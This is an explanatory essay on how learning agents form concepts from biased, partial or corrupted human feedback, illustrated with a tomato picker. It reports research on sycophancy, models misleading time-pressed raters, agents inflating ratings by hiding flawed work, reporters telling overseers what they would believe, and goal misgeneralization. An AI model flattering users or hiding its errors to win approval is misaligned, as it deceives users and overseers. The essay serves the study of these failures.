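The picker will also be too confident. Each "not ripe" has a likelihood ratio of 9 against ripeness, so a picker that treats eleven such answers as independent will calculate a ratio of 9¹¹, or about 31 billion. But the eleven teachers unanimously reject at least 5% of ripe fruit, so the true ratio can't exceed 20. Estimating each teacher's reliability from how often the teachers agree, as Dawid and Skene did, makes this worse, because a twelfth teacher who recognized Emeralds would look less reliable than the others for disagreeing with them.

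### The teacher's reaction as a rival referent

Bias can also change what the picker's concept is about. Suppose the picker has a touch sensor that can detect ripeness, and it has to work out whether the labels track ripeness or the teachers' beliefs about ripeness, which in this greenhouse are based on redness. Under either explanation, teachers give the wrong label by accident 10% of the time. Both explanations predict the same labels for ordinary fruit. For a ripe Emerald, the probability that a teacher says "not ripe" is 90% if labels track the teachers' beliefs and 10% if they track ripeness.

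Each labelled Emerald therefore multiplies the odds by 9 in favour of the teachers' beliefs. Even if the odds started at a million to one in favour of ripeness, seven Emeralds would be enough to make them favour the teachers' beliefs, and the picker would meet that many in about 140 fruits. Unlike independent noise, this bias makes the picker more confident in the wrong concept as labels accumulate.

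*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, is about this rivalry. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people can check on it only through cameras that a thief might tamper with. The AI may know that the diamond is gone even though the cameras still show it, so people train a "reporter" to answer questions about what the AI knows. The reporter could learn to report either what is true or what a person watching the cameras would believe.

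Mistaken labels favour a reporter that outputs what people would believe over one that answers truthfully, just as raters' shared mistakes do in RLHF. If every mistaken label were removed, the labels would favour neither reporter, because both give the same answers wherever people judge correctly.

Chatbots show a related fault called *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with users at the cost of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found it in five AI assistants. The paper also found that, in human comparisons of the kind used in RLHF, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, and that participants rated the sycophantic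 answers as better.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become noticeably more flattering. OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the users who tried it in advance seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. A trial that measures whether users like the answers can't detect this problem, because pleasing users is what the model has learned to do.

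A model that gives a sycophantic answer may still represent the facts correctly, much as the picker might recognize a ripe Emerald by touch and leave it on the vine because the teachers would object. Determining whether the model's concept of truth has changed, or only its answers, requires looking inside the network.

### Why an agent can't learn the errors from behaviour alone

Perhaps the agent could learn a teacher's standard and her mistakes together by watching everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour doesn't separate them. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The agent already knows the behaviour π perfectly, and looks for a pair such that

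$$p(R) = \pi$$

Any reward at all will fit some planner, since a planner may ignore the reward and produce π regardless. Suppose a gardener always picks red tomatoes and leaves ripe Emeralds. She might:

- want ripe fruit, and wrongly believe that Emeralds are unripe
- want red fruit, and pick it without error
- want to avoid red fruit, and always do the opposite of what she wants
- want nothing, and pick red fruit by reflex

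Each explanation predicts every pick she makes. Choosing the simplest, as is usual when theories fit equally well, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The last three add only a few lines to that description, so no other explanation can be much simpler.

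A sensible explanation of a person's behavior probably needs a longer description than some alternatives, because it has to specify the person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human values and errors would have to include thousands of such details. Reversing the sign of both the reward (what the person wants) and the planner (how the person chooses actions) also gives an explanation of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite.

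The proof that the silly explanations are near the minimum length assumes a reasonable programming language. The claim that the sensible explanation is longer is a conjecture, supported by informal arguments. I find the conjecture plausible, but even without it, the reversed-sign result is enough to show that simplicity is not a reliable guide.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an agent needs *normative assumptions*, which it can't get from observation. People constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. One candidate is that people are usually sincere when they say what they want. The gardener can't remove the need for that assumption by saying she wants ripe fruit, because saying so is also behaviour, and someone who did the opposite of what they wanted might say the same.

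### How wrong a model of the teacher can be

Designers therefore have to assume some model of the teacher, and no model of a person will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in that model are harmless. They counted an error as harmless if, given unlimited data, the best behaviour under the learned reward would be exactly the same as under the true one.

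If the agent assumes that the teacher always chooses perfectly, any error in that assumption can mislead it. The noisily rational model is much more robust, since it still finds the best behaviour if the teacher's most common choice in every situation is one of the best available. The agent could still learn the best behaviour from a gardener who picks ripe Emeralds 60% of the time, but a gardener who leaves them 60% of the time would mislead it, because her usual choice is wrong. The model ranks all possible behaviours correctly only if its sole error is in β, the number for how reliably the teacher picks better options.

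All the standard models go wrong if they use the wrong *discount rate*, which is how much less a person values a reward when she has to wait for it. Suppose the gardener picks a half-ripe tomato worth 6 to her today instead of waiting a day for it to be worth 10, because she counts tomorrow's value at half. An agent that assumes she counts it at 90% will conclude that the half-ripe tomato is probably worth 9 or more. Mistakes about what the teacher's actions lead to are equally damaging.

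These results apply a strict standard, under which a reward that is wrong in one trivial case fails. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked instead how far the learned reward would be from the true one. They first showed that when the teacher chooses from a continuous range of actions, even an arbitrarily small error in the agent's model of the teacher can lead the agent to learn a very wrong reward. But this requires a contrived teacher, whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data.

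They also proved a more hopeful result. If θ* stands for the true reward's parameters and θ̃ for the learned ones, then

$$E\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c} \times (\text{average error in the model of the teacher})$$

So halving the model's error halves the limit on the squared error in the reward. The constant *c* comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make them more likely to choose vanilla. Many kinds of behaviour seem to satisfy this assumption, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that doesn't.

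They then tested the idea in small grid worlds and in a game about landing a spacecraft. The ten people who played the game tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways to reach the landing pad. The agent's estimate of where the pad was improved as its model of these players improved. This is encouraging, but the agent had only one number to learn in each test, such as the position of the pad, and human values involve more than that.

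Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, also object to the measure of distance between reward functions. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for each ripe tomato differ by only 0.02 but lead to opposite behaviour, while rewards of 1 and 100 differ by 99 and lead to the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate use a measure that is zero only when two reward functions rank all behaviours the same way, and conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

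The two groups disagree less than it appears. Hong and colleagues show that better models help under certain conditions, and Skalse and Abate show that this isn't guaranteed in general. Hong and colleagues also accept that a new environment can magnify a small error in the reward. For example, an agent that is wrong only about Emerald tomatoes makes few mistakes among mostly red tomatoes, but many in a greenhouse planted with Emeralds.

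### Teachers who see only part of the situation

A teacher with the right concept will still misjudge what she can't see. People who rate a chatbot's answer, for example, may not see the web pages it consulted. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what RLHF learns from such ratings. If *s* is what happened and *o*(*s*) is what the teacher saw of it, she rates the outcome at

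$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')$$

Here *G*(*s′*) is the true value of a possible outcome, and *B* is the probability she assigns to that outcome given what she saw. Standard RLHF trains the agent to maximize this rating, not the true value.

Suppose the picker has bruised some fruit. If it leaves the bruised fruit on top, where the teacher can see it, the crate is worth 5. If it buries the bruised fruit at the bottom, the fruit around it spoils and the crate is worth 4, but the crate looks exactly like a sound one worth 10. A trusting teacher thinks only 10% of clean-looking crates have bruised fruit at the bottom, so she rates each of them at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. The picker then gets a rating of 9.4 instead of 5 by burying the bruised fruit. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the agent improves its rating by making the teacher overestimate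 its work.

Suspicion causes a different problem. If the teacher thinks that 95% of clean-looking crates hide bruises, she rates them at 4.3, and the picker no longer gains by burying bruised tomatoes. But a sound crate also gets 4.3. The picker can get a higher rating by spending half the morning laying out every tomato for inspection, even though the lost time reduces the value of its work from 10 to 7. This is *overjustification*, in which the agent sacrifices real value to avoid looking worse than it is.

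Lang and colleagues proved that if the teacher's partial view leads her to rate another behaviour above the truly best one, an agent trained by RLHF to get the best ratings must show at least one of these two faults. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the teacher and that she chooses noisily but rationally given her beliefs. Real teachers are less consistent, which is unlikely to reduce the problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that people working under a time limit accepted more wrong answers from models trained with RLHF, although the training had not made the models better at the tasks.

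An agent that knows exactly what its teacher believes may still be unable to work out her values. Suppose it knows she thinks 10% of clean-looking crates have hidden bruises, and it infers from her choices that she values clean-looking crates at 9.4 on average. She might value sound crates at 10 and bruised ones at 4. But values of 9 and 13 would give the same average, and would mean she prefers crates with hidden bruises. The agent can't tell which pair is correct, however many of these choices it sees, unless it also has a comparison that separates sound crates from bruised ones.

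### Teachers with different concepts

A teacher may also see everything but think about it differently from the learner. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. She thinks of all buildings as obstacles, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows about the unlocked door will conclude that she likes fast food.

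Rane and colleagues simulated walkers in grid mazes that had a pink goal, a yellow goal and blocks with passages through them. Some walkers ignored the passages. One of these preferred pink but could reach it in only one of three mazes, so it went to yellow in the other two. An agent that inferred only rewards inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow, while one that also considered whether the walker had noticed the passages correctly inferred that it preferred pink.

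Of 100 people given the same task, 70% identified the preference in that difficult case, and at least 98% did so in each of the other three. Their judgements correlated at 0.97 with the judgements of the agent that considered both rewards and concepts, and at 0.76 with the other agent's, though correlations across only four cases are weak evidence. The task was also easier than it would be in real life, because the researchers had told both the agent and the participants which feature a walker might overlook.

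Rane and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems have to align their concepts before they can try to align their values. The maze supports the weaker claim that an agent needs some idea of the concepts a person is using to learn her values from what she does, but needn't use those concepts itself.

Human teachers don't all share the same concepts. In *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts*, Pera, Martino and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.6 billion drawings of common things from 236 countries and territories. Drawings of a single concept often fell into several distinct types, and the variation was greatest for things people handle. Similarities between cultures' drawings matched established measures of cultural distance 45% more closely than similarities in text did.

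A drawing shows what someone pictures first, not everything she thinks a word covers. Someone who draws every tomato red may still recognize a green one. But a hurried teacher may well label by that first picture, and teachers from one place may then make the same mistake. The comparison with text also suggests that their written answers could hide the difference.

### Pooling teachers who want different things

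When teachers disagree about what is good, RLHF usually combines their comparisons without recording who made which. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call the missing information *hidden context*. They prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of being preferred to another.

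Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit by reading about it, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Including the information is worth an average of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units per user. But users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

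A comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average value people place on each option from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Pooling people's comparisons does rank options by average value when the differences between people behave like random noise that is independent and equally spread across all the options. It can fail when a minority cares intensely about a few options. People who give feedback may also have a reason to exaggerate, as voters do under a Borda count.

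When raters apply different standards, an agent trained on their combined feedback may learn a concept that matches none of theirs. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a dataset in which raters judged half the answers by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness ratings scored the harmful answer higher 4% of the time, and one trained only on the helpfulness ratings did so 52% of the time. A model trained on both did so 25% of the time, because its concept of a good answer was a blend of the two standards.

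The proposed remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. The ranges were wider when the data mixed the two standards, so the method detected the disagreement without labels for it. Ranking answers by the low end of their range reduced the 25% to 13% in the better version of the method, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

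### Corrupted reward signals

Feedback can also go wrong after the teacher gives it, or when there is no teacher. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. The robot could infer that being in the shower is highly rewarding or that the sensor is broken.

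If the rewards a robot observes could be corrupted in any way, the robot can't tell what the true rewards are. For every world that fits its observations, another fits them equally well, in which all the true rewards are reversed and the corruption hides the reversal. Everitt and colleagues proved that whatever strategy the robot uses, its worst-case loss will be at least half that of the worst possible strategy.

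Everitt and colleagues showed that an agent can do almost as badly as possible even if it treats the reward as evidence about a true value, as external reference semantics recommends. This can happen when the agent can move around freely, most places are good, and only two places have faulty signals. With ten places that might be faulty and rewards between 0 and 1, it can lose 0.9 per step. The agent settles in the place that seems best on the evidence, and in the worst case that evidence is false. It learns about a place's reward only while it is there, so nothing contradicts a faulty reading.

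Faulty feedback is less of a problem if the agent can learn about one place while it is in another. Suppose places A and B are each worth 0 or 1, and the signal is faulty in at most one of them. If the agent hears in both places that A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, this must be true, since otherwise both signals would be faulty. If it can learn about A only in A and about B only in B, hearing the same two values leaves three possibilities: both are worth 0, both are worth 1, or only B is worth 1.

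If at most *q* sources are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward from more than 2*q* sources by majority vote, or from a single source that it knows to be safe. The theorem assumes that every source that isn't corrupt is exactly right. Everitt and colleagues point out that it suits broken sensors better than human bias, because a person keeps her mistaken beliefs wherever she is.

### When the remedies work

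Designers can build the bias into the agent's model of the teacher. If the picker knows that its teachers have only grown red varieties, it can ignore what they say about green fruit and trust them about the rest. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that wrongly assuming noisy rationality hurt an agent's inferences far more than the irrationality itself did. One of their simulated people was short-sighted and walked to a nearby reward because she couldn't see a better one further off. An agent that knew she was short-sighted could allow for it, while one that assumed noisy rationality concluded that the distant reward couldn't be much better.

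This remedy depends on knowing which bias the teacher has, and it works only if the feedback can still distinguish between her possible values after the agent allows for that bias. Lang and colleagues tested it on four simulated cases in which standard RLHF failed. Modelling what the teacher could see produced the best behaviour in three of them, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. They also proved that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the model of her beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

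Varied teachers help if their mistakes differ. By the rule for corrupt sources, if up to eleven teachers may share a mistake, the picker needs 23 in all, and the other twelve have to be right. Finding one person who has grown Emerald would be much easier, but the picker would need a way to identify her as the one to trust, because a majority vote would discard her answer along with the random mistakes. Methods that flag disagreement instead of averaging it away can at least show a designer which fruit to ask her about.

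An objective check, such as a sugar meter, doesn't depend on the teachers' beliefs, but it has to cover the cases they get wrong. If 5% of the fruit are Emeralds, the picker would have to test 59 fruits at random to have a 95% chance of including one. A single test would be enough if the picker chose a fruit that is green but soft, for which redness and ripeness give different predictions. The meter reading also has to count for more than the teachers' labels. If training gives it the same weight as each label, eleven mistaken teachers will outweigh it. Even an accurate reading can mislead, because sugar content is only a sign of ripeness. Similarly, a program can pass all its tests and still contain a bug.

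If raters are misled because they lack information, letting them see more helps. A teacher who can tip out the crate will find the bruised fruit. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few thorough inspections with many quick ones, or letting people question the agent about what it did. Questioning helps only if the agent reports what it knows, which brings back the problem of the diamond in the vault. More information also does little for a teacher whose concept is wrong. If she thinks every green tomato is unripe, she will call a ripe Emerald unripe however closely she examines it.

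## How to measure whether a concept tracks its referent

The builders of an agent need to know how far they can rely on its concept and where the concept will fail, but they rarely need to know whether it is grounded in some absolute sense. In his 2018 post *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, Stuart Armstrong proposed making this practical question the main one. He complained that people had mostly asked how symbols could in theory be grounded, and had neglected whether a particular symbol is well grounded for a particular concept.

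In his definition, a variable X inside an agent is a symbol for a property x, over a set of environments E, if knowing X makes it possible to predict x well in E. The choice of E matters because a sceptic who denies that an agent understands something will usually describe a situation in which it would fail, while a defender describes one in which it succeeds, and both may be right about the situation they describe.

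### Bits about ripeness

Armstrong suggests measuring the prediction by *mutual information*, which is how much learning X reduces uncertainty about x. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. For a yes-or-no property with probability *p*, the uncertainty, or *entropy*, is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

and the mutual information is

$$I(X;x) = H(x) - H(x \mid X)$$

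The last term, the *conditional entropy*, is the average uncertainty about x that remains once X is known.

Suppose half the fruit in a greenhouse is ripe, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether each fruit is ripe. The tomato picker has an internal variable that is on for red fruit and off for everything else. If the red fruit are exactly the ripe fruit, the variable removes all the uncertainty and carries 1 bit of information about ripeness.

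Now suppose half the fruits come from Emerald plants, which stay green, and half of each variety is ripe. Out of 100 fruits, 25 are red, and all of these are ripe. The variable is off for the other 75, of which 25 are ripe Emeralds. The probability that one of those 75 is ripe is 1/3, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. So

$$I = 1 - (0.25 \times 0 + 0.75 \times 0.918) \approx 0.31 \text{ bits}$$

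| Share of fruit from Emerald plants | Information about ripeness | Correct if the picker treats "red" as "ripe" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 bit | 100% |
| 10% | 0.76 bits | 95% |
| 50% | 0.31 bits | 75% |
| All | 0 bits | 50% |

The picker is the same in every row, and only the environment changes. In the half-Emerald greenhouse, the variable still predicts redness perfectly, so by Armstrong's definition it is a better symbol for redness than for ripeness there.

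The figures are averages, so they can hide a complete failure on one variety. In the greenhouse with 10% Emerald plants, the picker is right about 95% of the fruit but wrong about every ripe Emerald. A builder should measure each variety separately as well as all the fruit together.

### From the laboratory to a clever adversary

Armstrong's simplest example is a neural network trained on pictures of black cats and white dogs. Its builders may think they have an animal classifier when they have a colour classifier. Armstrong holds that asking which one they have has no real meaning within the training set, where "black" and "cat" are synonyms. To separate the two concepts, someone has to show the network a white cat or a black dog.

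Armstrong's longer example concerns temperature. Searle had argued that a thermostat has no beliefs about temperature, and Armstrong thought the real problem was that its internal variable tracks temperature only in a narrow range of situations. He compared the thermostat with a person who strongly wants to report the right temperature and can use instruments, and with an idealized superintelligent robot with the same aim. He ran no experiment, so the table gives his expectations.

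| Environments | Thermostat | Motivated person | Ideal robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A controlled laboratory | Tracks temperature | Tracks it | Tracks it |
| Ordinary situations | Sometimes fails | Tracks it | Tracks it |
| A clumsy agent tries to deceive them | Fails | Mostly tracks it | Tracks it |
| A very clever agent tries to deceive them | Fails | Fails | Tracks it |
| Every possible environment | Fails | Fails | Fails in some |

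If a thermostat's thermometer is in direct sunlight, it will read too high, whereas a person would move the thermometer into the shade. If someone swaps the wire that leads into the thermostat, the reading may be unrelated to the temperature. But the thermostat's variable still tracks the current in whichever wire is connected, so Armstrong concludes that it measures current.

In the fourth row, Armstrong allows that people may not truly understand temperature, but he still sees a difference between the person and the thermostat. A deceived person could correct the estimate given the right information, while no information would help the thermostat.

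A low score may also mean that a variable tracks something other than the referent it was tested against. The human feeling of heat predicts air temperature poorly, because a fever, a chill or even anger can change the feeling, but it tracks how hot a person feels reasonably well. The scientific concept of temperature still grew out of that feeling.

In a later post, *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, Armstrong (2020) phrased the new question as "What are the symbols of A grounded as, and in what contexts?" He expected the answers to be messy and empirical, like working out what another person knows about a room that only one of you can see.

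### What the criterion leaves out

The definition assumes that someone has already picked out the variable inside the agent and the property outside it. One commenter on the 2018 post objected that Armstrong had assumed an ontology, meaning a ready-made division of the world into properties. Another argued that starting from variables assumes the link that needs explaining, since people learn to use cups before they have a word for them. Armstrong had said he was taking the variables as given, and he left the problem of finding them for later.

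Processing a camera image cannot add information about ripeness, so the raw image contains at least as much of that information as any concept the picker computes from it. If an examiner may choose any variable and any way of reading it, the picker will score well just because it has a camera.

An example from the 2020 post suggests a partial reply. A large encyclopaedia is written in Linear A, an undeciphered Minoan script, and a short text in both Linear A and English is enough to make it readable. A random string of characters could also be "translated" into facts about the world, but the key would have to contain nearly all those facts itself. By the same reasoning, a single on-off variable that matches ripeness is good evidence that the picker has the concept, while a reading that needs another large network to extract it is much weaker evidence. Researchers who probe activations face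 the same problem.

Even a short key for interpreting an agent's internal states can reflect the observer's categories instead of the agent's. Armstrong describes an agent that feels fear and disgust together only in cold surroundings. An observer can treat the combination as a symbol for "cold" and use it to predict the temperature, even though the agent has no concept of cold.

A variable can also correlate with a property without being about it. Mutual information is symmetric, so ripeness carries as much information about the picker's variable as the variable carries about ripeness, but a tomato's ripeness isn't about the variable. A variable also has mutual information with every property that correlates with it, including the disjunctive properties that trouble causal theories of content. Nor does mutual information depend on which value of the variable goes with ripeness. A variable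 that is on for every unripe fruit and off for every ripe one carries as much information about ripeness as one that does the reverse, but a picker that treated "on" as "ripe" would harvest only the unripe fruit.

A low score also doesn't distinguish a wrong concept from a false belief. Someone who has seen only white rabbits might use "gavagai" to mean white rabbits, or to mean rabbits while believing that all rabbits are white. Armstrong points out that the two would behave alike in every situation met so far. A picker that leaves a ripe Emerald on the vine may likewise have a concept of redness, or a concept of ripeness and a mistaken belief about how ripe fruit looks. To test for the difference Armstrong saw between the deceived person and the thermostat, a builder could tell the picker about Emerald and see whether it then looks for some other sign of ripeness.

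Finally, some concepts have no clear value in strange environments. Armstrong thinks that "natural" is well defined only in a narrow range of cases, and that "good" applies fairly clearly to human beings but people have to choose how to extend it to other agents. If a case has no right answer, an agent that can't classify it hasn't misunderstood the concept. For example, if someone grew tomato flesh in a vat, a builder would have to decide what "ripe" meant for it before grading the picker's answers.

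### An audit with six parts

Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, deal with some of these objections by measuring several things separately. They published an earlier version of the audit in 2025. Before any test, the examiner declares an evaluation tuple, *E* = (*k*, *t*, *U*, *P*). For a kitchen robot that hears "the red mug to the left of the bowl", its members might be:

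- *k*, the context: handling objects in this kitchen
- *t*, the type of meaning: which object the words pick out, as opposed to what follows from them or what they commit a speaker to
- *U*, the disturbances: changes of lighting, viewpoint and background noise
- *P*, the reference distribution: the range of scenes and requests from which the test cases come

The examiner also specifies what each expression should mean and how to measure the distance from that meaning. For objects in a picture, the distance can depend on how much two regions overlap. Suppose the mug covers 100 pixels and the robot picks out a region of 100 pixels, 80 of them on the mug. Together the regions cover 120 pixels, so the overlap is 80/120, or 0.67, and the distance is 0.33. Choosing a mug on the wrong side of the bowl adds a penalty.

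| Part of the audit | What it asks | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Do the mechanisms belong to the agent, and did it acquire them by learning or evolution? | The robot learned to link "mug" to what it sees, instead of relying on a table the examiner added |
| Preservation | Does each single word have the right meaning? | "Red" and "mug" pick out the right things |
| Correlational faithfulness | Do whole expressions have the right meaning? | The full phrase picks out the right mug |
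| Etiological faithfulness | Does a mechanism cause success now, and did training keep it for that reason? | The robot does worse with its visual module switched off, and training kept the module because it helped |
| Robustness | How far does the meaning move under a disturbance? | The phrase picks out the same mug in dim light |
| Compositionality | Does the meaning of the whole follow from the parts, even in new combinations? | The robot can follow "the blue bowl to the right of the mug" the first time it hears it |

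Correlational faithfulness is close to Armstrong's criterion, except that it compares meanings directly and so would catch a variable that is the wrong way round. The etiological part adds cause and history. For a mechanism *M*, the 2025 version defines the average causal effect as

$$\text{ACE}(M) = E\left[\Pr(\text{success} \mid do(M = \text{on})) - \Pr(\text{success} \mid do(M = \text{off}))\right]$$

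where "do" means that the examiner switches the mechanism on or off instead of waiting for this to happen. In an all-red greenhouse where half the fruit is ripe, a colour mechanism might raise the picker's success from 50%, which is guessing, to 100%, an effect of 0.5. In an all-Emerald greenhouse it would stay at 50%, an effect of zero. Among the kinds of evidence Quigley and Maynard recommend is changing the relevant property while holding incidental ones fixed, and Emerald does this because its ripeness changes and its colour doesn't.

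A lookup table of phrases and objects could score perfectly on correlation. It would fail the etiological part if someone had written it into the robot, because its success in training would not be the reason it was there. It would probably also fail on new combinations. Testing for robustness exposes another weakness of rule-based systems, which may work perfectly on correct input but fail on a typo such as "car" for "cat".

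The separate scores can also locate a fault. Quigley and Maynard audited an agent in a small grid world and found that it interpreted its six basic words accurately (the largest discrepancy was 0.098, for "west") but failed on a combination that they had withheld. Combining its own interpretations of the words by the declared rule would have given the right answer, so the fault was in how the agent combined them. A single correlation for the whole phrase would have shown the failure but not its cause.

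A mechanism's selection history was harder to measure. In both the grid world and a pilot study of word vectors, Quigley and Maynard found evidence that a mechanism contributed to present success. But they could not establish in either case that training had kept the mechanism because of that contribution, as selection-history theories of content require.

They also accept that agreement with a declared standard may show only that the agent conforms to the examiner's choice. Writing the standard down lets others criticize it but doesn't make it correct.

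### Right answers from wrong concepts

An agent can give the right answer every time and still have concepts that don't track their referents. The clearest cases come from *neuro-symbolic* systems, in which a neural network reads concepts from an image and a set of logical rules derives the answer from them. Training usually supplies only the correct answers, because labelling every concept is expensive. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews *reasoning shortcuts*, in which the network assigns the wrong concepts but the rules still produce the right answers.

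In one example, a car has to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will always stop correctly. The error becomes dangerous if engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance might then drive at people.

Their smallest worked case uses two bits and a label that depends on whether they differ. To apply this to tomatoes, suppose the picker sees two at a time, and the teacher says only whether the pair is "matched" (both ripe or both unripe) or "mixed". The network classifies each tomato as ripe or unripe, and a rule converts the two classifications into "matched" or "mixed".

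| True pair | Readings that give the right answer |
|---|---|
| Both unripe | Both unripe, or both ripe |
| Both ripe | Both unripe, or both ripe |
| Only the first ripe | Only the first ripe, or only the second |
| Only the second ripe | Only the first ripe, or only the second |

There are four true pairs and four possible readings of each, so the network could assign readings to pairs in 4⁴ = 256 ways. For each pair, two readings lead to the right answer, so 2⁴ = 16 assignments always give the right answer. One of these reads every pair correctly, and the other 15 misread at least one. More data can't help, because the count already assumes training data that cover every kind of pair and contain no labelling errors.

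One of the 15 always reads the first tomato as unripe and reads the second as ripe exactly when the pair is mixed. Its answers are all correct, but if all four pairs are equally common, each reading carries 0 bits of information about the ripeness of the tomato it describes. Another swaps "ripe" and "unripe" throughout. Each of its readings carries a full bit, but anyone who took the labels literally would harvest the unripe fruit.

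If *M* combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, they multiply the number of assignments that fit by *M* to the power *M*. Three combinations make the car stop (a pedestrian, a red light, or both), so the stopping rule allows 3³ = 27 assignments, 26 of them wrong.

If the network has to judge each tomato separately, using the same function for both, only the correct assignment and the complete swap remain possible. One correctly labeled tomato would then show which one is right. The teacher could also rule out the swap by saying how many of the two tomatoes are ripe instead of whether they match.

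More varied examples help when the rule can distinguish the concepts. Marconato and colleagues describe a system that learns to read handwritten digits from their sums. If it is trained only on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, it can read the 4 as a 3 and the 5 as a 6 and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 determines the 5 and therefore the 4, and adding 5 + 3 = 8 determines the 3 and therefore the 2.

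Before training, builders can count the possible shortcuts with a program called countrss, which turns the task into a logical formula and counts its solutions. But the number of possible assignments grows extremely fast with the number of concepts, and the count doesn't predict what a particular network will learn. Shortcuts also don't matter to someone who needs only the final answers under the same conditions as in training.

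### The agent that ran past the coin

Reinforcement learning can leave a goal just as ambiguous. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. They called this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent had kept its skills but pursued the wrong goal.

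The agent might have been looking for the wall at the end rather than just going right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going. But the *critic*, the part of the agent that estimates how good a situation is, gave its highest scores just before the wall. The agent therefore contained two variables that tracked different things, neither of them the coin, and an examiner's conclusion would have depended on which one they measured.

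In another test, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This was a mistake only if the researchers had meant "line" and not "yellow thing", and its training had not distinguished between the two.

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun by placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

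Later work also shows why a success rate needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of *CoinRun* levels. A simple program that kept moving and jumping to the right got it in 55.50%, just by running into it, so the agent's success rate is little evidence that it had learned to look for coins. The researchers thought the trained agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding monsters and holes.

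Their own agent explored 50 of the new levels without any reward, then formed two hypotheses about what the reward had been for. One amounted to reaching the right-hand side and the other to getting the coin. A person looked at a picture illustrating each and chose the coin. After further training on that hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for a version that pursued both goals without asking. The company that ran the test also owns the algorithm. The method closely resembles treating a written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted.

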